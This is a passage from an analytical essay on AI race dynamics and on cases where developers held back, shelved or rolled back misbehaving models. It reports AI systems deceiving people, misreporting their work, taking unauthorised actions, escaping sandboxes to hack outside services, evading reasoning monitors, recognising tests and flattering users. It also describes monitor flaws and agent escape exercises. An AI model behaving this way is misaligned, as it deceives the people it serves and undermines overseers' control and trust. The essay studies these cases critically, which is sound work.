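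More decisive races are usually more dangerous because developers gain more by cutting corners. Decisiveness also changes the effect of publishing capabilities. Competitors compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety sharply when they learn that they are close. With μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is the safer arrangement when m is below about 6 and the more dangerous one when m is higher.

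One historical case shows what can happen when a competitor wrongly believes it is behind. In the late 1950s the Soviet leadership exaggerated its missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States built up rapidly. By 1961, when it learned that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A developer that overestimates its rival could also race to close a gap that doesn't exist.

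Emery-Xu and colleagues also examined races in which the loser's technology can cause harm too. This is closer to the AI industry, where runners-up also release models. The more the loser contributes to the overall danger, the less safety both sides choose. Each side bears the full burden of its own caution, but that caution protects it less when the other side's technology can also fail.

### Followers with little to lose

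In the original game, a wider lead is safer when capabilities are public. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found exceptions in *Safety Not Guaranteed* when they allowed competitors to wait. In their draft, two states develop a risky technology and may learn more about it in each period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that is safer because the state understands it better. Both states would rather lose the race than share a disaster.

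A follower with a reasonable chance of winning may gamble on risky technology, because it will probably lose if it waits. The leader may then deploy early too, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. If the follower caught up, it could perform as well with a version it understood better, and the danger would fall. This gamble requires high enmity and a capable follower. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up.

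Improving safety can also backfire. In one of their examples, with e = 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the follower can hold off on deploying its most powerful version while it is behind. Above 20%, the leader can hold off too, and if the follower catches up, both can choose the weaker version. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% therefore makes an eventual disaster more likely, although further reductions lower the danger because both states are already deploying their most powerful versions. Similarly, a partial repair might persuade a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

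Some experimental evidence supports the idea that developers who are behind take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' choices were linked to their position in the race, their opponent's behaviour and how the first round had gone. These findings came from exploratory analyses rather than tests registered in advance. The race was also short, and the experiment studied risks to the players themselves rather than harm to others.

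A leader might also use its lead to persuade a follower to hold back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact doesn't require an outside enforcer, but when the rewards for winning are high, it works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and follower.

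### The risk of exposure

*To regulate or not* (Han et al., 2019) models the race as many development steps. At each step, a team either spends resources on safety precautions or skips them and moves faster. Skipping them can cause a setback that hurts only that team, and the probability of a setback is proportional to how often the team has skipped precautions.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a version with customers. The teams share the market at each step in proportion to their speed, but a careless team that is caught earns nothing because customers won't adopt its product. Suppose the market is worth $100 million per step, precautions cost $10 million, and a careless team moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one. Two careful teams earn $40 million each. If one becomes careless, it takes 60% of the market, or $60 million, unless it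 is caught. If the chance of being caught is one in three, it expects to earn $40 million, so it gains nothing by being careless.

That calculation leaves out the setback and the prize for finishing first. A large prize can make carelessness worthwhile even when exposure is likely. For a company deciding whether to retire a model, it still matters whether customers would notice the fault, as discussed earlier, but so does how much the speed gained by keeping the model would help the company finish first.

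### When developers can stop or pause

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, while in a trust dilemma, each would prefer to hold back if it could count on the other to do the same. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that international competition over superintelligence is a trust dilemma. If the technology would give its owner a decisive military advantage, they reason, a race for it also risks war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, similarly argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Both arguments are about national governments facing catastrophe, and a company whose model cheats on coding tests has much less to fear from keeping it in use.

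Two recent papers study how much danger it takes to make profit-seeking firms stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at a constant speed until each stops for good. The risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits rises as the leading firm advances, and disappears once both have stopped. A firm keeps going as long as further progress raises its profits at a faster rate than the risk of losing them all.

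Rivalry makes a firm's profits grow faster as it advances, because it also takes market share from its competitor. In one example, a firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.3 from its own progress alone, and the risk of disaster at time t is 0.2 × exp(0.4t). If the firms always split the market evenly, they stop advancing at t = 1.0. If market shares depend on relative capability, with a sensitivity of 1, continuing adds 0.5 to the profit growth rate when the two firms are level. At least one of them then continues until t = 1.9 or later, possibly until t = 3.5.

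These limits hold when each firm immediately sees the other stop. If detection is slow enough, a firm that stops falls behind its rival while the danger continues. Racing forever can then be an equilibrium, in which neither firm gains by stopping alone and disaster is certain. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it can tempt a firm that has only moderate trust in its rival's rationality to wait for the rival to stop first.

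Stopping for good is more like closing a research programme than retiring one model. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) allows firms to pause and resume. Safety research advances at a speed g, compared with a maximum of 1 for capabilities, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Let h measure how dangerous it is to race ahead from the point where safety has kept up. Then:

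- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), two level firms can't sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing.
- If h is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and keeping to a safe pace are equilibria.
- If h is above (1 − g)α, keeping to a safe pace is an equilibrium and always racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, h = 0.9 and the leader can slow down until its rival catches up. If the rival would then also keep to a safe pace, both stay safe permanently. If the rival would race regardless, slowing down lowers the leader's expected profits by about 1.5%, so the leader races too. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. At g = 0.9, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

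In the cooperative outcome, the leader gives up its entire lead because it expects its rival to be careful afterwards. This happens only if the danger is large enough to threaten both firms' profits. Most misbehaviour that developers have dealt with so far probably falls below the lower boundary, where neither firm holds back for fear of a shared disaster. A company that discards a model for such a fault needs another reason, such as its customers, the law or its own standards.

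Secrecy makes this cooperation harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose newest models stay hidden until release. If g is 0.5 and a rival takes six months to notice, a firm that secretly races can build a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms can sustain a safe pace only if this delay is short enough. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models would help by shortening it.

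Neither game lets a firm withdraw a model after a warning. Firms know the level of danger from the start and never discover a fault in something they have already built. A pause in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also leaves existing capability in place. If that capability is ahead of safety, it stays dangerous throughout the pause, whereas retiring a faulty model could remove the danger.

### The most optimistic developer

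A harmful release can happen even if no developer wants to win. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who care only about the common good and can each take some action alone. If each follows their own judgement, the action will happen too often, because it depends only on whoever most overestimates its benefits.

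Suppose five well-meaning developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a harmful release is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. With ten developers, it is 65%. Developers use similar tests and read the same research, so they tend to make the same mistakes. That lowers the chance that at least one of them is wrong, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence that a release is safe.

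Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity that would discourage people from acting alone. A developer that followed it would treat its rivals' restraint as a sign that its own estimate might be too favourable. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that even Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record doesn't clearly support the principle. The unilateralist's curse, like the argument that someone else will release the model anyway, matters more for a dangerous skill than for a bad disposition.

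### What these models leave out

Armstrong and colleagues' race ends with one decisive victory, whereas AI companies release new models several times a year. A developer that loses first place can often win it back, so discarding one model should set it back less than their game implies. Repeated releases also let rivals respond to one another's caution. But if developers use each model to help build the next, a month lost now could lead to a longer delay later.

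Most of these games also leave out customers. In the original model, the second team gains by overtaking the leader, however badly it behaves. If it expected customers to leave over a visible fault, it would have less reason to overtake, and the leader could be more cautious. A fault that customers liked, as some like flattery, would have the opposite effect.

The winner also does not take the whole AI market, since several companies can sell similar models at once. A company that comes a close second may lose some customers but still have a profitable business. A lower e captures part of this, but in the original game even the tiniest difference in score still decides the winner. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profits vary smoothly with both firms' capabilities, and firms still race when the danger is low.

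All these games also treat each developer as a single decision-maker with fixed preferences. In a real company, safety staff, product managers and investors may disagree about the same fault. If any one of five reviewers can block a release, the most pessimistic reviewer decides (the unilateralist's curse in reverse). But if a chief executive can overrule all five, their judgement may have no effect. Two companies with the same lead and the same misbehaving model could therefore make opposite decisions.

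## Models held back before release

OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed decisions to keep a model from the public or to stop training one. The table lists six of these decisions, from May 2025 to November 2026. Misbehaviour was the main reason for only some of them. In the others, the company mainly feared that people would misuse or steal the model. Those cases don't test corrective selection directly, but they indicate how much delay a developer with close rivals will accept.

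| What the company held back | Main reason | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Deception | Never released | A later snapshot went on sale in May 2025 |
| Claude Mythos (Anthropic) | Possible misuse for hacking | February to June 2026 | General release with stronger safeguards |
| Training of models meant for release (OpenAI) | A break-in by its own models, and a new model's hacking skill | Two weeks, announced on 18 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra went on sale on 3 September |
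| Training of its most capable models (OpenAI) | A model got around its internet restrictions | 11 days from 20 September 2026 | Training resumed without the model involved |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Deception and unauthorised actions | Shelved on 28 September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale on 17 November |
| Pretraining of its next model (Anthropic) | Security and alignment work | At least six weeks from November 2026 | Start planned for January 2027 |

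### An early snapshot of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card, a report on how the developer tested the model. It included an assessment by Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception. Apollo examined an early snapshot, mostly in scenarios that told it to pursue some goal at any cost. The snapshot schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside the company. In some tests it tried to write self-spreading programs, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself, although Apollo doubted that these efforts would have worked in practice.

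Anthropic attributed most of this to the snapshot readily following harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Further training reduced the problem. Anthropic then judged from its own tests that the finished model deceived people about as often as other recent models.

Anthropic probably lost little by passing over this snapshot, because the company might never have sold it even if Apollo had found nothing wrong. The case is good evidence that outside testers can find deception before release and that a developer will act on their findings. Because Anthropic did not have to give up a finished product, the case is only weak evidence about how competition affects a developer's willingness to retire a model.

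### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had more to lose with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved days or weeks before its planned release. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without human help. But it was worse than GPT-6 Astra, the model it would have replaced, at telling users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when that might have been unsafe.

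GPT-6.1 Astra made more effort to overcome obstacles than its predecessor, and this persistence may also have led to its unauthorised actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that developers have to balance keeping a model within its limits against avoiding "lazy" behaviour, in which the model makes too little effort when it meets an obstacle. Training a model to persist can lead it to get around obstacles in ways nobody authorised, unless it also learns where to stop.

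OpenAI had recently raised its standard on this point. After its models broke into another company's systems in July, it built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while GPT-6 Astra never did, so even a slightly worse result from its successor would stand out. The press accounts give no score for GPT-6.1 Astra, only Jain's remark, quoted by Rai, that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

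GPT-6 Astra did less well in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in simulations the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that the real target relies on. A developer's standard for release depends a good deal on which tests it uses. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra, which overreached in the government test, while it shelved the successor for overreaching in OpenAI's own tests.

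#### The length of the delay

OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra but gave no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. It did so the day before its annual developer conference, where it had often presented new products. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale 50 days later, on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

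OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so customers got a new top model between two and a half and seven weeks later than planned, a shorter delay than the 50 days suggest. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old and still on sale. OpenAI also sold smaller 6.1 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, which its developer guide *Using GPT-6* describes as offering "near-Astra performance" at a lower cost.

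Rivals overtook GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was cheaper and ranked higher on a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out, it scored 62 on that index, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 but behind Fable 5.2 at 65, while GPT-6 Astra stood at about 57 (Mynavi News, *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表*, 2026).

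OpenAI did better on other measures, so the delay evidently did not leave it unable to compete. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the cost per task, though IBTimes UK notes that Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks. OpenAI also set its input and output prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra.

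Nobody outside OpenAI knows how GPT-6.1 Astra would have ranked. If it had come out in mid-October with the same 62 points, OpenAI would have had a stronger product for about a month but would still have lost first place on this index when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

#### Whether the hold could pay for itself

The earlier formula for a single company gives a rough idea of how dangerous GPT-6.1 Astra had to look before shelving it made commercial sense. In the illustrative case with close rivals, each week of delay cost the company $100 million and a serious incident cost it $5 billion. A delay of two and a half to seven weeks would therefore cost $250 million to $700 million. To be worth that cost, the shorter delay would have to remove a risk of a serious incident above 5%, and the longer one a risk above 14%.

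Those thresholds are probably too high for OpenAI, because it already had a strong model to sell and lost only the extra profit from a better one. If that halved the weekly cost, the thresholds would fall to 2.5% and 7%. OpenAI's models had broken into other companies' systems that summer, so its managers could easily have put the risk above those levels. Customers might also have noticed this model's faults quickly, at least when it used a tool they had not approved.

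Discarding GPT-6.1 may have wasted little computing time. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the September release, claimed that GPT-6.1 already existed by then and that OpenAI could do most of its training within a week. If so, it probably shared its pretraining with GPT-6 Astra, and shelving it risked losing only the final stage of training. OpenAI couldn't have started repairing it immediately, because it had paused training of its most capable models and did not resume until 1 October.

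#### How the replacement behaved

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new model's performance with GPT-6 Astra's. That comparison doesn't show whether OpenAI trained the shelved model further or went back to an older one. Further training would mean OpenAI held the shelved model back while repairing it, whereas going back to an older one would mean OpenAI retired it, though the retired model may have taken little time to produce.

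According to the system card that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving long tasks with tools. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

OpenAI therefore seems to have returned to roughly GPT-6 Astra's standard on unauthorised actions, though the summary does not score them separately. The model it released was somewhat worse than GPT-6 Astra at honest reporting, and OpenAI had shelved another model seven weeks earlier partly for the same reason. Leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than misstating what one has done. Outsiders can't tell how much the reporting had improved without scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI evidently accepted some decline from GPT-6 Astra.

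Even the good scores may be too favourable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising tests as tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, as Ofria's digital organisms did. The blogger thezvi expects tests to become more misleading over time and concludes that OpenAI is losing ground when its scores only stay level. The results are not enough to support that conclusion, because a more capable model could recognise more tests without behaving differently in them.

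OpenAI also expanded its monitoring for unauthorised actions, so it is relying partly on catching misbehaviour that training did not remove. Honest reporting matters especially for this model because it is the first public model that OpenAI has rated "High" in capability for AI self-improvement. OpenAI warns that such models could mislead researchers about experiments and so compromise later models.

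Despite competition, OpenAI shelved a model more capable than anything it had on sale. It is much less clear whether competition affected the standard for the replacement. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, but the timing alone doesn't show that it would have waited longer, or insisted on better reporting, if Anthropic had released nothing.

### Training that OpenAI stopped

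In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible, according to *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* in the Bulgarian newspaper Standart. A check before release could not have prevented this harm, because it happened during internal testing.

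OpenAI says it immediately stopped runs on its research computers in which its frontier models could execute code. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when the company announced the pause on 18 August. Meanwhile, OpenAI used smaller runs to assess how its models behaved and to gather more evidence that they were aligned.

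Misbehaviour was only part of the reason for OpenAI's new safety measures, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) traces both to the Hugging Face break-in and to the company's finding that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have reached a critical level of hacking skill. OpenAI slowed the model's release to add safety tests because of this skill, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said after the launch that the model would be "worth the wait".

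The company says that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but outsiders can't tell from this how much time or money was involved. The delay to GPT-6 Astra also can't be attributed to one cause, because an equally capable but perfectly obedient model would have needed many of the same protections against criminals.

#### The September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training got around its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot for help with its task. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run, which should have stopped automatically, continued. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI then paused all other training,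 evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. It told reporters that the model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

The company also abandoned the model, writing that "we will not resume training this particular model". By the definition used here, that counts as retiring it before release. The company did so even though, by its own account, the training already penalised the behaviour correctly. A company that wanted to do the minimum could have closed the gap in its network, relied on that penalty to correct the model, and continued training.

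OpenAI's decision is better evidence of corrective selection than the early Claude snapshot, because OpenAI ended a training run it would otherwise have continued. It is hard to tell how much OpenAI gave up, since the model was a research project still in training and may have been far from any product. As Hendrycks warns, a successor trained by the same method could learn the same behaviour.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying the wider pause lasted 11 days. Much of the company's training may have stopped for less time, because OpenAI first stopped the affected run and only later decided to pause the rest. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident, but it must have prepared the release before then.

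During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

In October, two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also reported a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They had found it in a review earlier in the year, and OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every flaw affecting its products' safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

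Both pauses mainly improved OpenAI's ability to contain and monitor its models. This reduces the harm a model can do, but a model that looks for gaps in a network will keep looking after engineers close the known ones. In the Price equation, better containment alone changes neither which models have successors (the selection term) nor how those successors differ from them. Abandoning the research model did affect the selection term, and the smaller training runs in August may have helped OpenAI choose better-behaved models.

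The pauses, one of two weeks and one of 11 days, were also short compared with the typical lead of about seven weeks. Competition may have shortened them, as in the earlier example of gradual repair. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had finished the urgent repairs.

### Delays to prevent misuse and theft

Anthropic accepted a much longer delay with its Mythos models, which are highly skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. It first had the models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei says Anthropic held Mythos back for four months for safety* that only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them until then.

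Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later listed this decision among nine that he said had hurt the company commercially. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. He was answering a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, and had an interest in making the sacrifice look large.

Still, the claim is plausible. Four months is more than twice as long as the median leading model stays in first place. By October, Anthropic itself said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The partners' use of Mythos must have reduced the disadvantage of waiting, since Anthropic could learn from their experience and build customer relationships.

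This delay shows that a company with close rivals can tolerate a wait of months. But Anthropic was waiting for better safeguards against misuse by users, so the case is weak evidence of what it would do with a model that deceived people. Developers have delayed models for fear of misuse since at least 2019, when OpenAI judged GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full.

A company can also lose customers after release because of its safeguards against misuse. Amodei says rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point for their own models. A company that corrected a model's overreach too broadly could also lose customers if the model then refused legitimate work.

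#### Anthropic's next model

In an essay on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the Associated Press, he wanted the time to strengthen security and improve alignment, and no particular incident had prompted the decision. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei also called for rules that would slow every leading developer.

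This is a precaution rather than corrective selection, because Anthropic had no misbehaving model to discard. It could still improve later selection, because engineers who understand alignment better before training have less to repair afterwards. Carlsmith describes safety and capability as advancing at different speeds, which is a reason to value time to study alignment even when nothing has gone wrong.

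Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay could use up half of it. He added that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which is broadly in line with Epoch AI's figure of seven months for the average gap.

How much progress Anthropic loses from the delay also depends on how fast it would otherwise have moved. METR, which reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, the models improve as much in six weeks as they did in 12 weeks then. Anthropic is giving up less than that, because it can still improve its existing models through further training while pretraining is delayed.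 Most of the setback will come when the next generation of models arrives later than it otherwise would have.

Anthropic kept releasing products during the pretraining delay. Tech Trenches, a technology blog sharply critical of the announcement, points out that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 both came out on 9 November. The delay therefore did not keep any product from customers that autumn. Delaying a finished model would have immediately reduced the company's sales.

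### Evidence of what the delays cost

On 26 October, before Amodei's essay, Anthropic made public its S-1, the document in which a company describes its business and risks to investors before selling shares on an American stock exchange. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic disclosed in the filing that it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new model by over a month so that it could better protect its weights against theft. The company also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue.

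These statements deserve more trust than an essay, because a company that misleads investors in such a document can face legal penalties. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something. But a list of risks describes what might happen and usually includes too much. It supports the premise that a developer can lose ground to rivals by showing restraint, but doesn't measure how much. The passage about the delay also gives protection against theft as the reason, so it doesn't confirm that Anthropic was waiting for better alignment too.

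#### What the share price can reveal

Anthropic's shares had been trading for 11 days when Amodei published the essay. They rose 15.9% that day, from about $92 to $106.45. If investors had bid up a company's shares despite learning that it was falling behind its rivals, that would suggest that restraint is cheap or even profitable.

The rise in Anthropic's share price is poor evidence for that conclusion. MSCI was adding the shares to its stock indexes at the end of the same day, so the many funds that copy those indexes had to buy them. Tech Trenches reports that the price rose about 7% in the morning and concedes that it can't say how much of that the essay caused.

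Even without the index funds, 30 November would have been the wrong day to look for the cost of the delay in the share price. Anyone who had read the S-1 knew before trading began on 19 November about a delay of more than a month, so the price should have reflected that cost from the start. The essay also proposed new laws, and investors may have expected them to burden smaller competitors more than Anthropic. At most, the price suggests that a public commitment to wait did not alarm investors.

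#### What outsiders can verify

Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. A company in that position could describe an ordinary schedule change as a sacrifice, or quietly shorten a delay after receiving credit for it.

The objection applies to the other cases to different degrees. Customers could see that Mythos was not generally on sale in the spring of 2026, but had to take Anthropic's word that it had existed since February. OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own tests for a description of the model's faults. A pause in training leaves the least public evidence, because the company's existing products keep working. Customers also cannot tell whether a developer still uses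 a model internally after refusing to sell it.

According to the blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly appeared close to product launches or financing events, though the blog acknowledges that it can't prove the timing was deliberate. If restraint attracts customers or investors, announcing it publicly is a poor measure of how much a company has given up. Competition could then also favour restraint, provided the delay is real, but a company that only claimed to be waiting would get the same benefit without delaying a release.

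Developers also choose which decisions to disclose, and they have much more reason to announce that they held back a misbehaving model than that they knowingly released one with similar faults. These cases therefore show that companies with close rivals sometimes hold back or abandon models, but not how often the same companies find a fault and release the model anyway.

All six cases come from two companies. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that safety and security concerns had delayed one of Meta's Muse models. He could have meant that the model behaved badly, that it had dangerous skills, or both. Delays that other developers do not explain are even harder to interpret, because the model may simply not be good enough to sell yet.

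## Models withdrawn or restricted after release

After release, a developer learns far more about how its model behaves, but by then people have started to rely on it. Suppose a model on sale has a fault, and a better replacement will be ready in T weeks. Until then the company could go back to an older version. That version earns d less each week, and going back also costs u once, through customers who cancel because they wanted the newer one. Let q be the chance per week that the fault causes a serious incident, which would cost the company L, as before. Going back pays when

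qL > d + u/T

Suppose the older version earns $10 million a week less than the new one, and an incident would cost $5 billion. Two days after release, hardly anyone depends on the new version, so the cost of upsetting customers by withdrawing it is close to zero, and the company should go back if the weekly risk of an incident is above 0.2%. A year later, upsetting attached customers might cost it $500 million. If the replacement is ten weeks away, that adds $50 million a week to the cost of going back, and the threshold rises to 1.2%. The company then has a reason to tolerate six times as much risk from the same fault.

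### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, after safety tests that some staff thought were rushed, and made it the standard model in ChatGPT. An April 2025 update made it flatter users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

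OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believes that this change and several others, each of which had looked useful on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company chose the update. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, which compare versions by giving them to different groups of users. Users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and its praise of users was exaggerated.

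OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have settled the disagreement, although Anthropic had built one in 2022. OpenAI launched HH because users had responded well to it, and admitted a week later that this was "the wrong call". The company had chosen HH from many versions by comparing their behavior, but one of its measures scored sycophantic versions higher, so a process meant to correct faults favored this one.

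Neither of the two posts OpenAI published about the episode mentions a rival or a deadline. A company without competitors might well have chosen HH too if it judged its chatbot by how often people returned. But competition probably had some influence on the choice of that measure, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries connect OpenAI's interest in usage with its need to make ChatGPT lucrative while competing directly with Google.

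OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users immediately began posting examples of absurd praise from ChatGPT, including a reply that a café serving soggy cereal had potential. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The day before the rollback, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

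The episode also changed OpenAI's release rules. The company had used its tests for deception and hallucination mainly to track progress, so a bad result did not automatically stop a launch. It now promised to let such behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. Its decision almost 17 months later to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of the model's dishonest reporting, is consistent with that promise.

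### The version that stayed

OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was also sycophantic. Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not go back further because it would have lost the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI therefore kept a model with a known fault as ChatGPT's default for more than three months, until August.

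Of the cases in the public record, this one best fits the argument that competition discourages developers from retiring capable but misbehaving models. OpenAI knew about the model's flattery, had earlier versions it could have restored, and kept the more capable one. Still, the reporters don't say that its managers were thinking about competitors, and any owner would have valued the added capability. The managers may also have considered the remaining flattery annoying rather than dangerous. At the time, the company's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of mental distress.

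Most of the harm that people later attributed to ChatGPT came from private conversations, and some of it happened before the April update. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide two weeks before OpenAI released that update, HH, so the version it later rolled back could not have contributed to his death. His parents sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied this and blamed his misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

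The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, most involving GPT-4o, according to a Wall Street Journal report on the model's removal carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. These collections have no comparison group, so they can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway. GPT-4o would also appear in most cases because it was the default model for so long.

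In October 2025, Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems than GPT-4o, which it had replaced as the default model. A laboratory at MIT also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises. Both results suggest that a safer model was possible, though neither measures how much harm GPT-4o had done.

### GPT-4o's return and final removal

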